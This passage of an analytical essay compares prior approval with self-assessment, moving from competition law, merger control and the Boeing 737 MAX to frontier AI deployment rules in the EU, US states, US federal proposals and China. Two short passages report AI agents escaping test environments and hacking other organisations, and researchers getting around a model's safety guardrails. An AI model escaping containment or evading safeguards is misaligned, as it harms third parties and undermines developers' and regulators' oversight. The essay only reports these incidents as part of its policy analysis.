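If two soft-drink makers have agreed on prices, waiting four or five years for a decision does limited damage. The authority can end the agreement, the firms can pay a fine, and customers can sue for what they overpaid. If a badly designed chemical plant explodes, no later decision can undo the harm, and the owner may not have enough money to compensate the victims. A legislator choosing between approval and self-assessment needs to know why later checks are too weak for some activities.

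### Shavell's four criteria

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares two ways of making firms careful. Liability makes them pay for the harm they do, while safety regulation holds them to a standard whether or not anyone gets hurt. The comparison uses four criteria: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

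Liability usually has the advantage where knowledge is concerned, because firms tend to know more about their own risks than regulators do. A dairy knows better than any official how often its pipes leak and what new ones would cost, and it will use that knowledge if it expects to pay damages to every customer its milk makes ill. An official without that knowledge may demand too much or too little. Regulation has the advantage when understanding the risk takes expensive research, which an authority can do once for all dairies. Liability also tends to cost less to run, because courts have work only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to pay its inspectors even in years when nothing goes wrong.

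The criteria of ability to pay and likelihood of escaping a lawsuit favour regulation. A firm whose assets are worth less than the harm it might cause has too little to lose from being sued. It also has less to fear if its victims are unlikely to sue, for instance because the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears decades later or has several possible causes. Shavell concluded that the law should directly regulate activities that seriously endanger health or the environment, and leave typical private accidents mainly to liability.

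Using regulation and liability together is generally better than relying on either alone. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that regulators reduce risk by the wrong amount because they lack information, and that liability also falls short because some firms escape suit or cannot pay in full. On this view, a developer or manufacturer that has obtained official approval should still be liable for harm.

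A standard can bind a firm without anyone approving its conduct in advance, as Article 101 has done since 2004. Shavell's criteria therefore help determine when liability alone is too weak, but not whether an official must examine each case first. That depends largely on whether the threat of a later penalty is enough to make firms obey.

### When a later penalty deters

A firm that cares only about money will obey the law if

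detection probability × penalty > gain from breaking the law.

Suppose a firm gains €10 million from a violation that the authority has a 10% chance of detecting and proving. The penalty then has to exceed €100 million to deter the firm. EU competition law caps a fine at 10% of the firm's worldwide turnover in the previous business year. For a firm with a turnover of €2 billion, the cap is €200 million, so the expected fine is at most €20 million, twice the gain. The law can deter this firm, but small changes in the figures reverse the result.

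| Turnover | Chance of detection | Fine | Expected fine | More than the €10 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2 billion | 10% | €200 million (the cap) | €20 million | Yes |
| €2 billion | 4% | €200 million (the cap) | €8 million | No |
| €500 million | 10% | €50 million (the cap) | €5 million | No |
| €2 billion | 10% | €24 million | €2.4 million | No |

The last row is included because the Commission starts from the firm's sales, not from the cap, when it calculates a fine. Under its 2006 guidelines, it takes up to 30% of the firm's yearly sales of the product concerned and multiplies this by the number of years. For cartels, it adds a one-off amount of 15% to 25% of yearly sales. If the firm sold €40 million of the product a year, the cartel lasted two years and the Commission used 20% for both parts, the fine would be €24 million. The chance of detection would have to be about 42%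 to deter the firm. Lawsuits by customers would add to the penalty, but the firm keeps its gain during a long investigation.

The authority also has to be willing to investigate. *Unilateral Practices, Antitrust Enforcement and Commitments* (Polo and Rey, 2022) models a firm that knows whether its business practice is harmful and an authority that knows only roughly how often such practices are harmful. An investigation is worthwhile if the chance that the practice is harmful, multiplied by the chance of finding proof and by the size of the harm, exceeds the cost of investigating. If an investigation costs €1 million, finds proof of a harmful practice half the time and would prevent €10 million of harm, the authority should open one only if it thinks the practice is more than 20% likely to be harmful.

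If only one in ten such practices does harm, the authority investigates none of them. Firms can predict this, so they go ahead with the harmful ones too, however large the official fine. Prior approval would not necessarily be better, because on the same figures, examining a case beforehand would also cost €1 million and prevent only €0.5 million of harm on average.

Polo and Rey also examined the Commission's power to accept a firm's promises instead of proving an infringement. They found that this power weakens enforcement when a practice is very likely to be harmful, because a firm that gets caught can offer a promise and avoid the fine. When a practice is less likely to be harmful, the power can either weaken or strengthen enforcement.

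### When the harm is larger than the firm

Suppose a company with assets of €200 million stores chemicals beside a town. There is a 1% chance of an explosion that would do €2 billion of damage, and a fire-protection system costing €5 million would remove the risk. The system is well worth buying, since it prevents an expected loss of €20 million. But the company cannot lose more than its €200 million, so its own expected loss is only €2 million, and it saves money by not buying the system. If its victims had only a 50% chance of winning in court, its expected loss would fall to €1 million. A bigger penalty would not help, because the company already cannot pay the full €2 billion.

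An authority can correct this without approving the plant in advance, if it acts before an explosion. If it inspects 30% of such plants each year and fines those without the system €20 million, the company faces an expected fine of €6 million and buys the system. Compulsory insurance can have a similar effect if the insurer inspects the plant before setting the premium. Both remedies require someone to know which precaution to demand. Some companies will also misjudge the odds or the chemistry, so if even one failure would be intolerable, the authority has good reason to examine every plant before it opens.

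Price-fixing seldom raises this problem. Most of the damage is money that customers overpay, which builds up over years, and the firms can usually repay much of it. The EU therefore took a smaller risk when it stopped requiring prior approval for agreements between firms than it would have taken by doing the same for chemical plants.

### Economic models of the 2004 reform

Loss, Malavolti-Grimal, Vergé and colleagues (2008) modelled the EU's change in *European competition policy modernization*, comparing notification with later monitoring by an authority that sometimes misjudges agreements. They found that later monitoring is better when the authority's probability of error is low, and notification is better when it is high.

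An example, with figures that are not from their model, shows how accuracy can have this effect. Suppose firms plan 100 agreements, each worth €10 million to them. Eighty would benefit the public by €5 million each, and 20 would harm it by €20 million each. The firms know which kind they have. Under notification, the authority examines all 100 and bans those it considers harmful. Under later checks, it examines one in four and adds a €60 million fine to each ban.

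If the authority errs in 10% of cases, a firm with a harmful agreement expects to pay €13.5 million (a quarter of 90% of €60 million) and drops the plan. A firm with a beneficial agreement expects to pay €1.5 million and goes ahead. Later checks stop the harmful agreements without anyone examining most of them. If the authority errs in 40% of cases, the expected fine for a harmful agreement is only €9 million, so all 20 go ahead.

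| | Authority errs in 10% of cases | Authority errs in 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | 72 beneficial and 2 harmful agreements remain: +€320 million | 48 beneficial and 8 harmful agreements remain: +€80 million |
| Later checks | 78 beneficial and no harmful agreements remain: +€390 million | 72 beneficial and 17 harmful agreements remain: +€20 million |

The totals leave out the cost of the examinations and any harm done before the authority acts. Including the cost would favour later checks, and including the early harm would favour notification, at least when the threat of a fine does not deter.

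In a 2001 working paper, *Competition Policy and Agreements Between Firms*, Bergès-Sennou, Loss and colleagues argued that a better understanding of markets could justify ending notification. This conclusion, reached before the Council adopted the reform, fits the Commission's argument that experience had made notification unnecessary.

The argument has two weaknesses. It treats notification as mandatory, but price-fixers did not notify. The error rate also depends partly on which system is used. Under notification, an authority with thousands of files has less time for each, so its judgements are worse. After notification ends, it sees fewer new kinds of agreement and may become worse at judging them.

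The model also explains why categorical rules are useful. Loss and colleagues found that a block exemption is best when the authority expects a type of agreement to be very beneficial, and an outright ban is best when it expects the type to be very harmful. In their 2005 working paper, this choice depends on what the authority believes before it looks at any particular agreement. When nearly all agreements of a type are alike, mistakes in judging individual cases may do more damage than a general rule.

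Depoorter and Parisi (2005), in *Modernization of European Antitrust Enforcement*, modelled another part of the reform, the overlapping powers of the Commission, national authorities and courts. They expected more agreements to benefit from the exemption because firms no longer needed a decision, but they also expected plaintiffs to look for the most favourable court.

### Learning from experience and the cost of undoing it

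Letting an activity go ahead can also show whether it is harmful. In the example above, the authority was as likely to err afterwards as beforehand. In the basic model of *Ex ante or ex post competition policy?*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2011) assume instead that nobody knows at first whether a merger will do harm, but everyone knows after it has been in place for a while. The authority can then reverse it, at a cost.

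Suppose a merger has a 40% chance of benefiting the public by €30 million a year and a 60% chance of costing it €30 million a year, for five years. The average result is a loss of €6 million a year, so an authority that can decide only once should block it. Now suppose it can look again after the first year. A good merger stays in place and brings the public €150 million. A bad one costs €30 million in its first year, plus the cost of undoing it. If undoing it costs €20 million, the expected result is

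0.4 × €150 million − 0.6 × €50 million = +€30 million.

The authority should therefore allow the merger and check it later. The advantage of checking later shrinks as the cost of undoing the merger rises, and disappears at €70 million. Above that, the authority should block the merger at the start.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) proved a general version in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*. If a firm is willing to go ahead despite the later check, the authority should block the activity beforehand only when its expected effect is negative and undoing it would cost more than a certain threshold. Harm done before the later check also counts in favour of blocking. In the example, the authority should block the merger if the bad outcome would cost the public more than €80 million a year, even if undoing the merger cost only €20 million.

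Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for checking afterwards. If the good outcome were worth €60 million a year and the bad one cost €50 million, the average would still be a loss of €6 million. But with these figures the authority should allow the merger unless undoing it would cost more than €150 million, because it can keep the larger gain if the merger turns out well and stop the loss after a year if it doesn't.

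This seems to contradict Loss and colleagues, who recommend checking beforehand when the authority is likely to be wrong. But the two results assume different kinds of ignorance. A year of experience can show whether a merger has raised prices, but waiting helps very little if the authority would still misread the evidence. Checking afterwards therefore requires an authority that can both recognise harm when it occurs and stop it.

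The firm's reaction complicates the choice. A firm may drop a useful project if the authority might later reverse it, particularly if the project is profitable only in the cases where the authority would stop it. The authority might then do better to promise not to reopen its decision, as it did for a fixed period when it granted an individual exemption. But the threat of a later check can also make a firm behave better. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that this might explain why Facebook limited message forwarding on WhatsApp, which reduced the spread of false information.

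A firm can also deliberately make its project harder to undo. Facebook bought WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014 with the approval of the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The European Commission had concluded that combining the two services would be technically difficult. It later fined Facebook for providing inaccurate information about this, though it said it had also considered the possibility that the services would be combined. Ottaviani and Wickelgren describe how Facebook later integrated them, which would make a break-up more expensive. The FTC sued in December 2020, and a federal judge ruled against the FTC in November 2025, more than eleven years after the deal. An authority that relies on later checks may need to forbid this kind of integration until it has finished its review.

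### Why mergers still need approval

The United States once relied on checking mergers afterwards. The Clayton Act of 1914 let the government challenge mergers, but the government struggled to stop them in time. Firms combined their factories and staff first, which was difficult to undo. They also had a reason to prolong the lawsuit, because they kept the merger's profits while it lasted. In 1976 Congress passed the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act, which makes firms report large mergers and wait before completing them. The EU has required notification since its first merger regulation, adopted in 1989.

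EU merger control is technically notification with a waiting period, because the law treats a merger as approved if the Commission misses its deadline. The first phase of review normally lasts 25 working days. Cosnita-Langlais (2015) reports in *Enforcement of Merger Control* that the Commission received 5,742 notifications between 1990 and January 2015 and opened in-depth investigations in 228 of them, or about 4%.

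That is roughly 235 notifications a year, slightly more than the 200 or so agreements firms notified each year in the 1990s, so the number of files cannot explain why approval was kept for mergers but dropped for agreements. Mergers are easier for an authority to handle. They are hard to keep secret, and the regulation covers only those above certain turnover thresholds. The deadline prevents a backlog, and the firms get a binding decision instead of a comfort letter.

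For most mergers the Commission uses a simplified procedure, a light kind of approval. The firms fill in a shorter form, and the Commission normally clears the merger without a market investigation. The procedure is open, for example, to competitors with a combined market share below 20%, and to a supplier and customer whose shares are below 30%. These limits resemble those in the block exemptions, but a firm relying on a block exemption doesn't notify anyone. Under the simplified procedure, the Commission learns of the merger before it happens and can switch to a full review if something looks wrong. This requires some paperwork from the firms and delays the merger by a few weeks.

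Notifying the authority of a merger can be expensive even when the authority has no objection. Cosnita-Langlais cites a 2004 estimate by the International Competition Network, an association of competition authorities, that firms' outside costs averaged €3.28 million per transaction, with a median of €821,000. A few countries have let firms choose whether to notify, but kept the power to undo unreported mergers. Choe and Shekhar, whose study Cosnita-Langlais reviews, found that this saved both firms and officials money in Australia. González and Benítez found that voluntary notification works only if the fine for wrongly failing to notify is high enough. Otherwise, notification should be mandatory above a certain size and voluntary below it. Australia made notification mandatory for larger mergers in January 2026.

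In 1999 the European Commission wanted to keep prior approval for large production joint ventures, which only produce goods for their parent companies. Like mergers, these ventures combine the firms' operations so closely that they are hard to undo afterwards. Only ventures with assets above a minimum value and not covered by a block exemption would have needed approval. The Commission planned to use the merger procedure, which it considered fast and effective, but also to test the ventures under the ban on restrictive agreements.

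The proposal was not adopted, and the merger regulation that took effect in 2004 covers a joint venture only if it operates as an independent business on a lasting basis. The two laundries with the shared €30 million plant therefore have to assess their agreement themselves. By the time an authority reviews it, they will have closed their old plants, so a ban could leave hospitals with fewer places to send their linen. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model suggests that such a plant is better suited to prior approval than a distribution contract, which the firms can end. The laundries do have a reason to be careful, since they would lose much of their investment if the agreement were banned.

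### Delegated checking and the Boeing 737 MAX

An authority that lacks the staff or expertise to check everything beforehand can let the applicant's employees do part of the work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new aircraft design, but since 2009 a unit of employees paid by Boeing has been able to certify on the agency's behalf that parts of a design meet the rules. This addresses Shavell's point about knowledge, because the people who know the aircraft best do the checking.

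The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had a new software function called MCAS, which pushed its nose down if a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

According to the US transportation department's inspector general, the FAA had handed 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing's unit by November 2016. These plans set out how the company would show that each part of the design met the rules. The agency had kept more of them at first.

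In the original design, MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail by about 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and extended the function to low speeds. The FAA's test pilots knew of the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those training officials, who removed MCAS from their report on what airline pilots needed to learn. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to MCAS, with results the pilot called catastrophic. U.S. House committee investigators found that Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about the test but had not told the FAA.

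The case is often cited against letting companies check themselves, and it does show how delegation can fail. The FAA delegated the examination of a system before it understood what the system did, and its approval then made the aircraft look more thoroughly checked than it was. But an agency that did all the checking itself would also have depended on Boeing to report the change. Full self-assessment would have left the same employees to judge the same design under the same deadline pressure. Boeing could pay for much of the harm and eventually lost billions of dollars, so the threat of liability was real, but it did not help because the decision-makers underestimated the danger.

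The later check was too slow as well. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a repair the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first, and the FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened it. Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate approval of a new and critical design feature until it has itself reviewed the feature, including the assumptions about how pilots will react. It also approves each person who joins a manufacturer's certification unit. The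 act forbids managers from interfering with these employees and protects those who report problems.

The FAA made a similar adjustment in production. In 2019 it took back Boeing's authority to issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. It returned part of that authority in September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This let the FAA compare Boeing's work with its own before deciding whether to delegate more.

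## Who decides on frontier model deployment in 2026

Neither the EU nor the United States has an authority that must approve each new frontier model, the way the FAA must approve each new aircraft design. Developers there decide when to release a model, and most of their legal duties concern what they test, publish and report. In China, the procedure is officially only a filing, but in practice developers have to wait for the internet regulator to clear a model before they offer it to the public. In late 2026, members of the US Congress proposed bills that would require approval or let the government block a release.

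### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models most heavily when they pose "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to do large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also add models below the threshold.

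The developer does not need a reply to this notification before it releases the model. But it must test the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

The Act doesn't define how much risk is too much. A code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025 gives more detail, but leaves much of that judgement to the developer. A company that signs the code writes down in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The company must consider at least four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. In some cases the full report may arrive up to 15 working days later, so the office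 may not read it until the public is already using the model.

The update described in the first section improves a model's programming ability and also makes it better at finding weaknesses in other people's code. If the new ability undermines the reasoning in the old report, a signatory has to redo the risk assessment and update the report before releasing the new version. No EU authority has to agree with the result. This is self-assessment with a duty to document, except that the signatory has to send the file to the authority without being asked.

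OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties still bind Meta, which must show by other means that it complies. Signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but it gives them less certainty than a block exemption would, because a regulator can still find a developer's assessment inadequate even if the developer followed the code.

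The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or have outside experts test it, and require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

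The Commission's first inquiries under these powers concern what happened before release. In October 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. As of 6 December it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January.

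It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers question whether it applies, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc also cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the sceptical lawyers are right, a check at deployment alone would not cover such incidents either, because a developer faces it only when it wants to release the model.

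### High-risk systems and the exemption that developers apply themselves

The AI Act has separate rules for finished AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing. A company that builds recruitment software on a frontier model has to meet these rules even if the model's developer has fully complied with the Act.

Under the Act, companies check most of these high-risk systems themselves before release, through a procedure called internal control. The company examines its own quality management and technical documents, declares that the system complies, and registers it in an EU database. An outside body must assess some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, mainly where the company has not fully applied official technical standards. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's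 existing procedure, which often includes outside assessment.

Article 6(3) lets some companies avoid even this check. A system in a sensitive area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights because it only

- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed,
- detects departures from a person's usual pattern of decisions, without replacing that person's judgement, or
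- prepares for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A tool that copies applicants' job histories into a standard form probably performs a narrow procedural task and so qualifies. If the company adds a feature that scores each applicant's reliability, the tool profiles people and becomes high-risk.

The company decides whether its system meets one of these conditions. It has to write down its reasoning before it puts the system on the market, show that reasoning to an authority on request, and register the system even though it considers the system exempt. An authority that disagrees can make the company comply with the full rules and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them.

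Article 6(3) works like a block exemption, except that companies must register when they rely on it. A market authority for AI could draw a random sample from the register and see how often companies had judged correctly, which competition officials cannot do because they have no list of exempt agreements. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration to save companies work, but the final text of the 2026 amendments kept it.

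The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for sensitive uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. There is therefore no record yet of how well companies apply the exemption.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts most of its duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. By the day they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a report with a summary of their risk assessment.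 They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

SB 53 falls between self-assessment and voluntary self-regulation. The developer writes its own standard and can change it if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. While the standard is in force, California's attorney general can sue the developer for breaking it. A cautious developer that promises more therefore takes on more legal risk.

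New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and the amended act replaces that ban with public disclosure and reporting requirements. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and large developers must file an ownership statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator.

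Penalties in California and New York are far below those in the EU. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Suppose a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion could gain $50 million by cutting its risk tests short and releasing a model three weeks early, and each authority has a 10% chance of detecting and proving this. The largest possible EU fine is $600 million, so the expected fine is at most $60 million, slightly more than the gain. In California, the expected penalty for one violation is at most $100,000.

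The state penalties may still work for the duties that are easiest to check. Anyone can see when a developer has not published a report, so the chance of detection is close to 100%, and a $1 million penalty is far more than the report costs. The penalties are much weaker against a developer that publishes a report based on poor tests.

California may soon go further. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 7 December 2026) describes the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. New York's amendments suggest that this has already begun.

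### Voluntary testing and the letter to Anthropic

The US government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give its predecessor access to new models before and after release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in 2026. CAISI looks mainly for dangers to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It reports its findings to the developer, which decides how to respond.

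President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 built on this arrangement. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order created a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive covering Claude Fable 5, which the company had released on 9 June, and its Mythos models. Mills reports that researchers had found ways around the models' safety guardrails and that the directive required export licences for them. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to notify a single company that it needs a licence for exports that would not otherwise require one. According to Mills, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly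 to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy of it.

The order and the letter do not formally contradict each other, because an export licence covers what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, while a deployment licence would also cover release to Americans. The practical difference may be small for a company with customers worldwide. The letter worked like the withdrawal of a block exemption, because it took away one company's freedom to act without permission after the model had been released. But the Commerce Department, unlike the European Commission, can act without publishing its evidence, so it can use its power faster, and other developers have less to learn from.

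The other federal measures are voluntary. On 29 September the White House published another executive order and an accord with six companies on "super intelligence". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

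The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then the companies also aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire an auditor as promised and still release several models before the auditor had reported on any of them.

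Some observers think the government already controls releases in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The June order suggests otherwise, and no published rule requires such approval. But a developer that has seen the government act against a competitor's model within three days of its release has good reason to find out beforehand whether officials object to its own.

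### How filing became approval in China

China's rules on algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies whose services can influence public opinion to file details of their algorithms within ten working days after the service starts. In August 2023, the Interim Measures for generative AI extended this filing requirement to chatbots and similar services, and required a security assessment. As written, these rules seem to combine a duty to inform with a self-assessment.

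In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, examines a model before its public release. The developer applies to the provincial office with its safety assessment, its test questions and information about its training data. Officials there test the model and pass the file to the national office, which publishes a list of the services that have completed the procedure. Baidu offered its chatbot Ernie Bot by invitation from March 2023, but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, when the first group of companies received clearance. By the end of 2024, 302 services were on the list.

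A technical standard from 2024 makes the tests fairly predictable. The developer must draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank and show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. Many of the tests concern political and other prohibited content, so passing them is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

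The filing works as an approval but is not legally one, so developers lack some protections that licence applicants have. China's law on administrative licences generally gives an authority 20 working days to decide and requires it to explain a refusal in writing, so that the applicant can appeal. A company that hears nothing for four months after filing has no decision to challenge and may not know which of its answers caused the problem. European firms with a comfort letter also lacked a binding decision, but they could carry out their agreement while they waited.

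In China, a company that builds a service on an unmodified model that has already completed the procedure usually only has to register the service with the provincial office. Tutoring software that runs on Baidu's model, for example, would not need the full examination. The regulator thus examines a few hundred models and lets many more services rely on the result. The Interim Measures also exempt research and tools that a company does not offer to the public, so they leave out much of what worries Western safety researchers, such as a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally.

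| Regime | Who decides on release | What the developer has to file or publish | What the authority can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer | Notification of the model; a model report if it signed the code | Test the model, require changes or withdrawal, and fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The company for most sensitive uses; an outside body must also agree for some others | An entry in the EU database, even for most systems it considers exempt under Article 6(3) | Order changes or withdrawal, and fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
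| California | The developer | A safety framework, a report on each model, risk summaries and incident reports | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | The developer | Similar documents and a statement of ownership | Sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal government | The developer | Nothing compulsory for a release as such | Require an export licence for a particular model |
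| China, public services | The internet regulator, in practice | A safety assessment, test questions and data on training | Order corrections or suspend the service |

China's experience is relevant to the United States because officials there turned a filing requirement into an approval requirement in practice, with little change to the law. They reviewed filings before acknowledging them, and companies complied because they could not risk offending the regulator. An American agency could do something similar with voluntary tests if developers came to believe that releasing a model without them would bring an export directive.

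### The bills before Congress

The three most developed federal proposals would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the proposals was law when Hashim and colleagues compared them on 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would test the model | Who would decide on release |
|---|---|---|
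| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, which would have to approve each model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The developer, if the model meets government standards and the Commerce Secretary does not block it |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The developer, unless the government blocks the model |

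The MONITOR Act is prior licensing in the strict sense. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Whoever drafts the final text will have to decide whether an update to an approved model needs a new approval.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government a more direct role in testing and would apply both before a company uses a model internally and before it offers the model to others. This would cover some conduct that the EU's research exemption may leave out. The Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

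*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties and that the emergency power is meant for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Celeste Maloy of Utah is the only Republican among the three sponsors. Hashim and colleagues consider this proposal the strongest of the three but criticise its timing, because most of its duties would start only after 18 months. The emergency power would start almost at once, so for more than a year the government could stop a model without the standards or evaluators meant to inform that decision.

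The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly opinion has moved. In July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original version with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and others. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill covering risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that grew with the size of the developer. It would also have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte does not formally sponsor, adds a power to block models and leaves stronger state laws in place. The revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards, so the government could block a model without a published standard that would let developers predict the decision.

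A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill with a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe releases. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a company could challenge a block in federal court and that the draft would override state AI laws. If the override were broad enough, it could replace the disclosure duties in California and New York with a federal power that officials might rarely use.

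Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that it would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage are at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. SB 53 uses similar figures to determine which risks a developer must study and disclose, but the draft uses them to limit when the government may act. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That is plausible if agencies would otherwise use general powers such as export control, as the June letter shows they can.

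Congress is unlikely to settle any of this in 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, as Hashim and colleagues note. Democratic control may help the stricter proposals, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

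### From self-assessment towards approval

European competition law began with prior approval and moved to self-assessment after about forty years. Frontier AI regulation is moving the other way. Developers in the EU and the United States already assess their own models, and the proposals in Congress would add a government veto or, under the MONITOR Act, a licence requirement.

A new licensing authority would therefore start with more information than the European Commission had in 1962. It would have several years of published frameworks, model reports and test results, and staff who had tested some of the models. That could shorten the period in which the authority must require approval in order to learn, although the models change much faster than distribution contracts did.

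It also means that American legislators can decide how a licensing requirement should end before they create one. Regulation 17 contained no test for when notification was no longer needed, and the system lasted for 37 years after the backlog of 1967. A licensing law for AI could specify in advance the evidence that would exempt a class of models from approval. Such a provision would be harder to add later, because companies that already held licences might prefer to keep a barrier to new competitors, and officials would have a procedure and a budget to defend.

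## Whether the competition-law argument holds for frontier models

The evidence that would justify exempting a class of AI models from approval depends on why approval stopped making sense for business agreements. The Commission never set out its reasons as one list, but its case for ending notification comes down to six premises:

1. Long practice has made the rules clear.
2. Approval overwhelms the authority.
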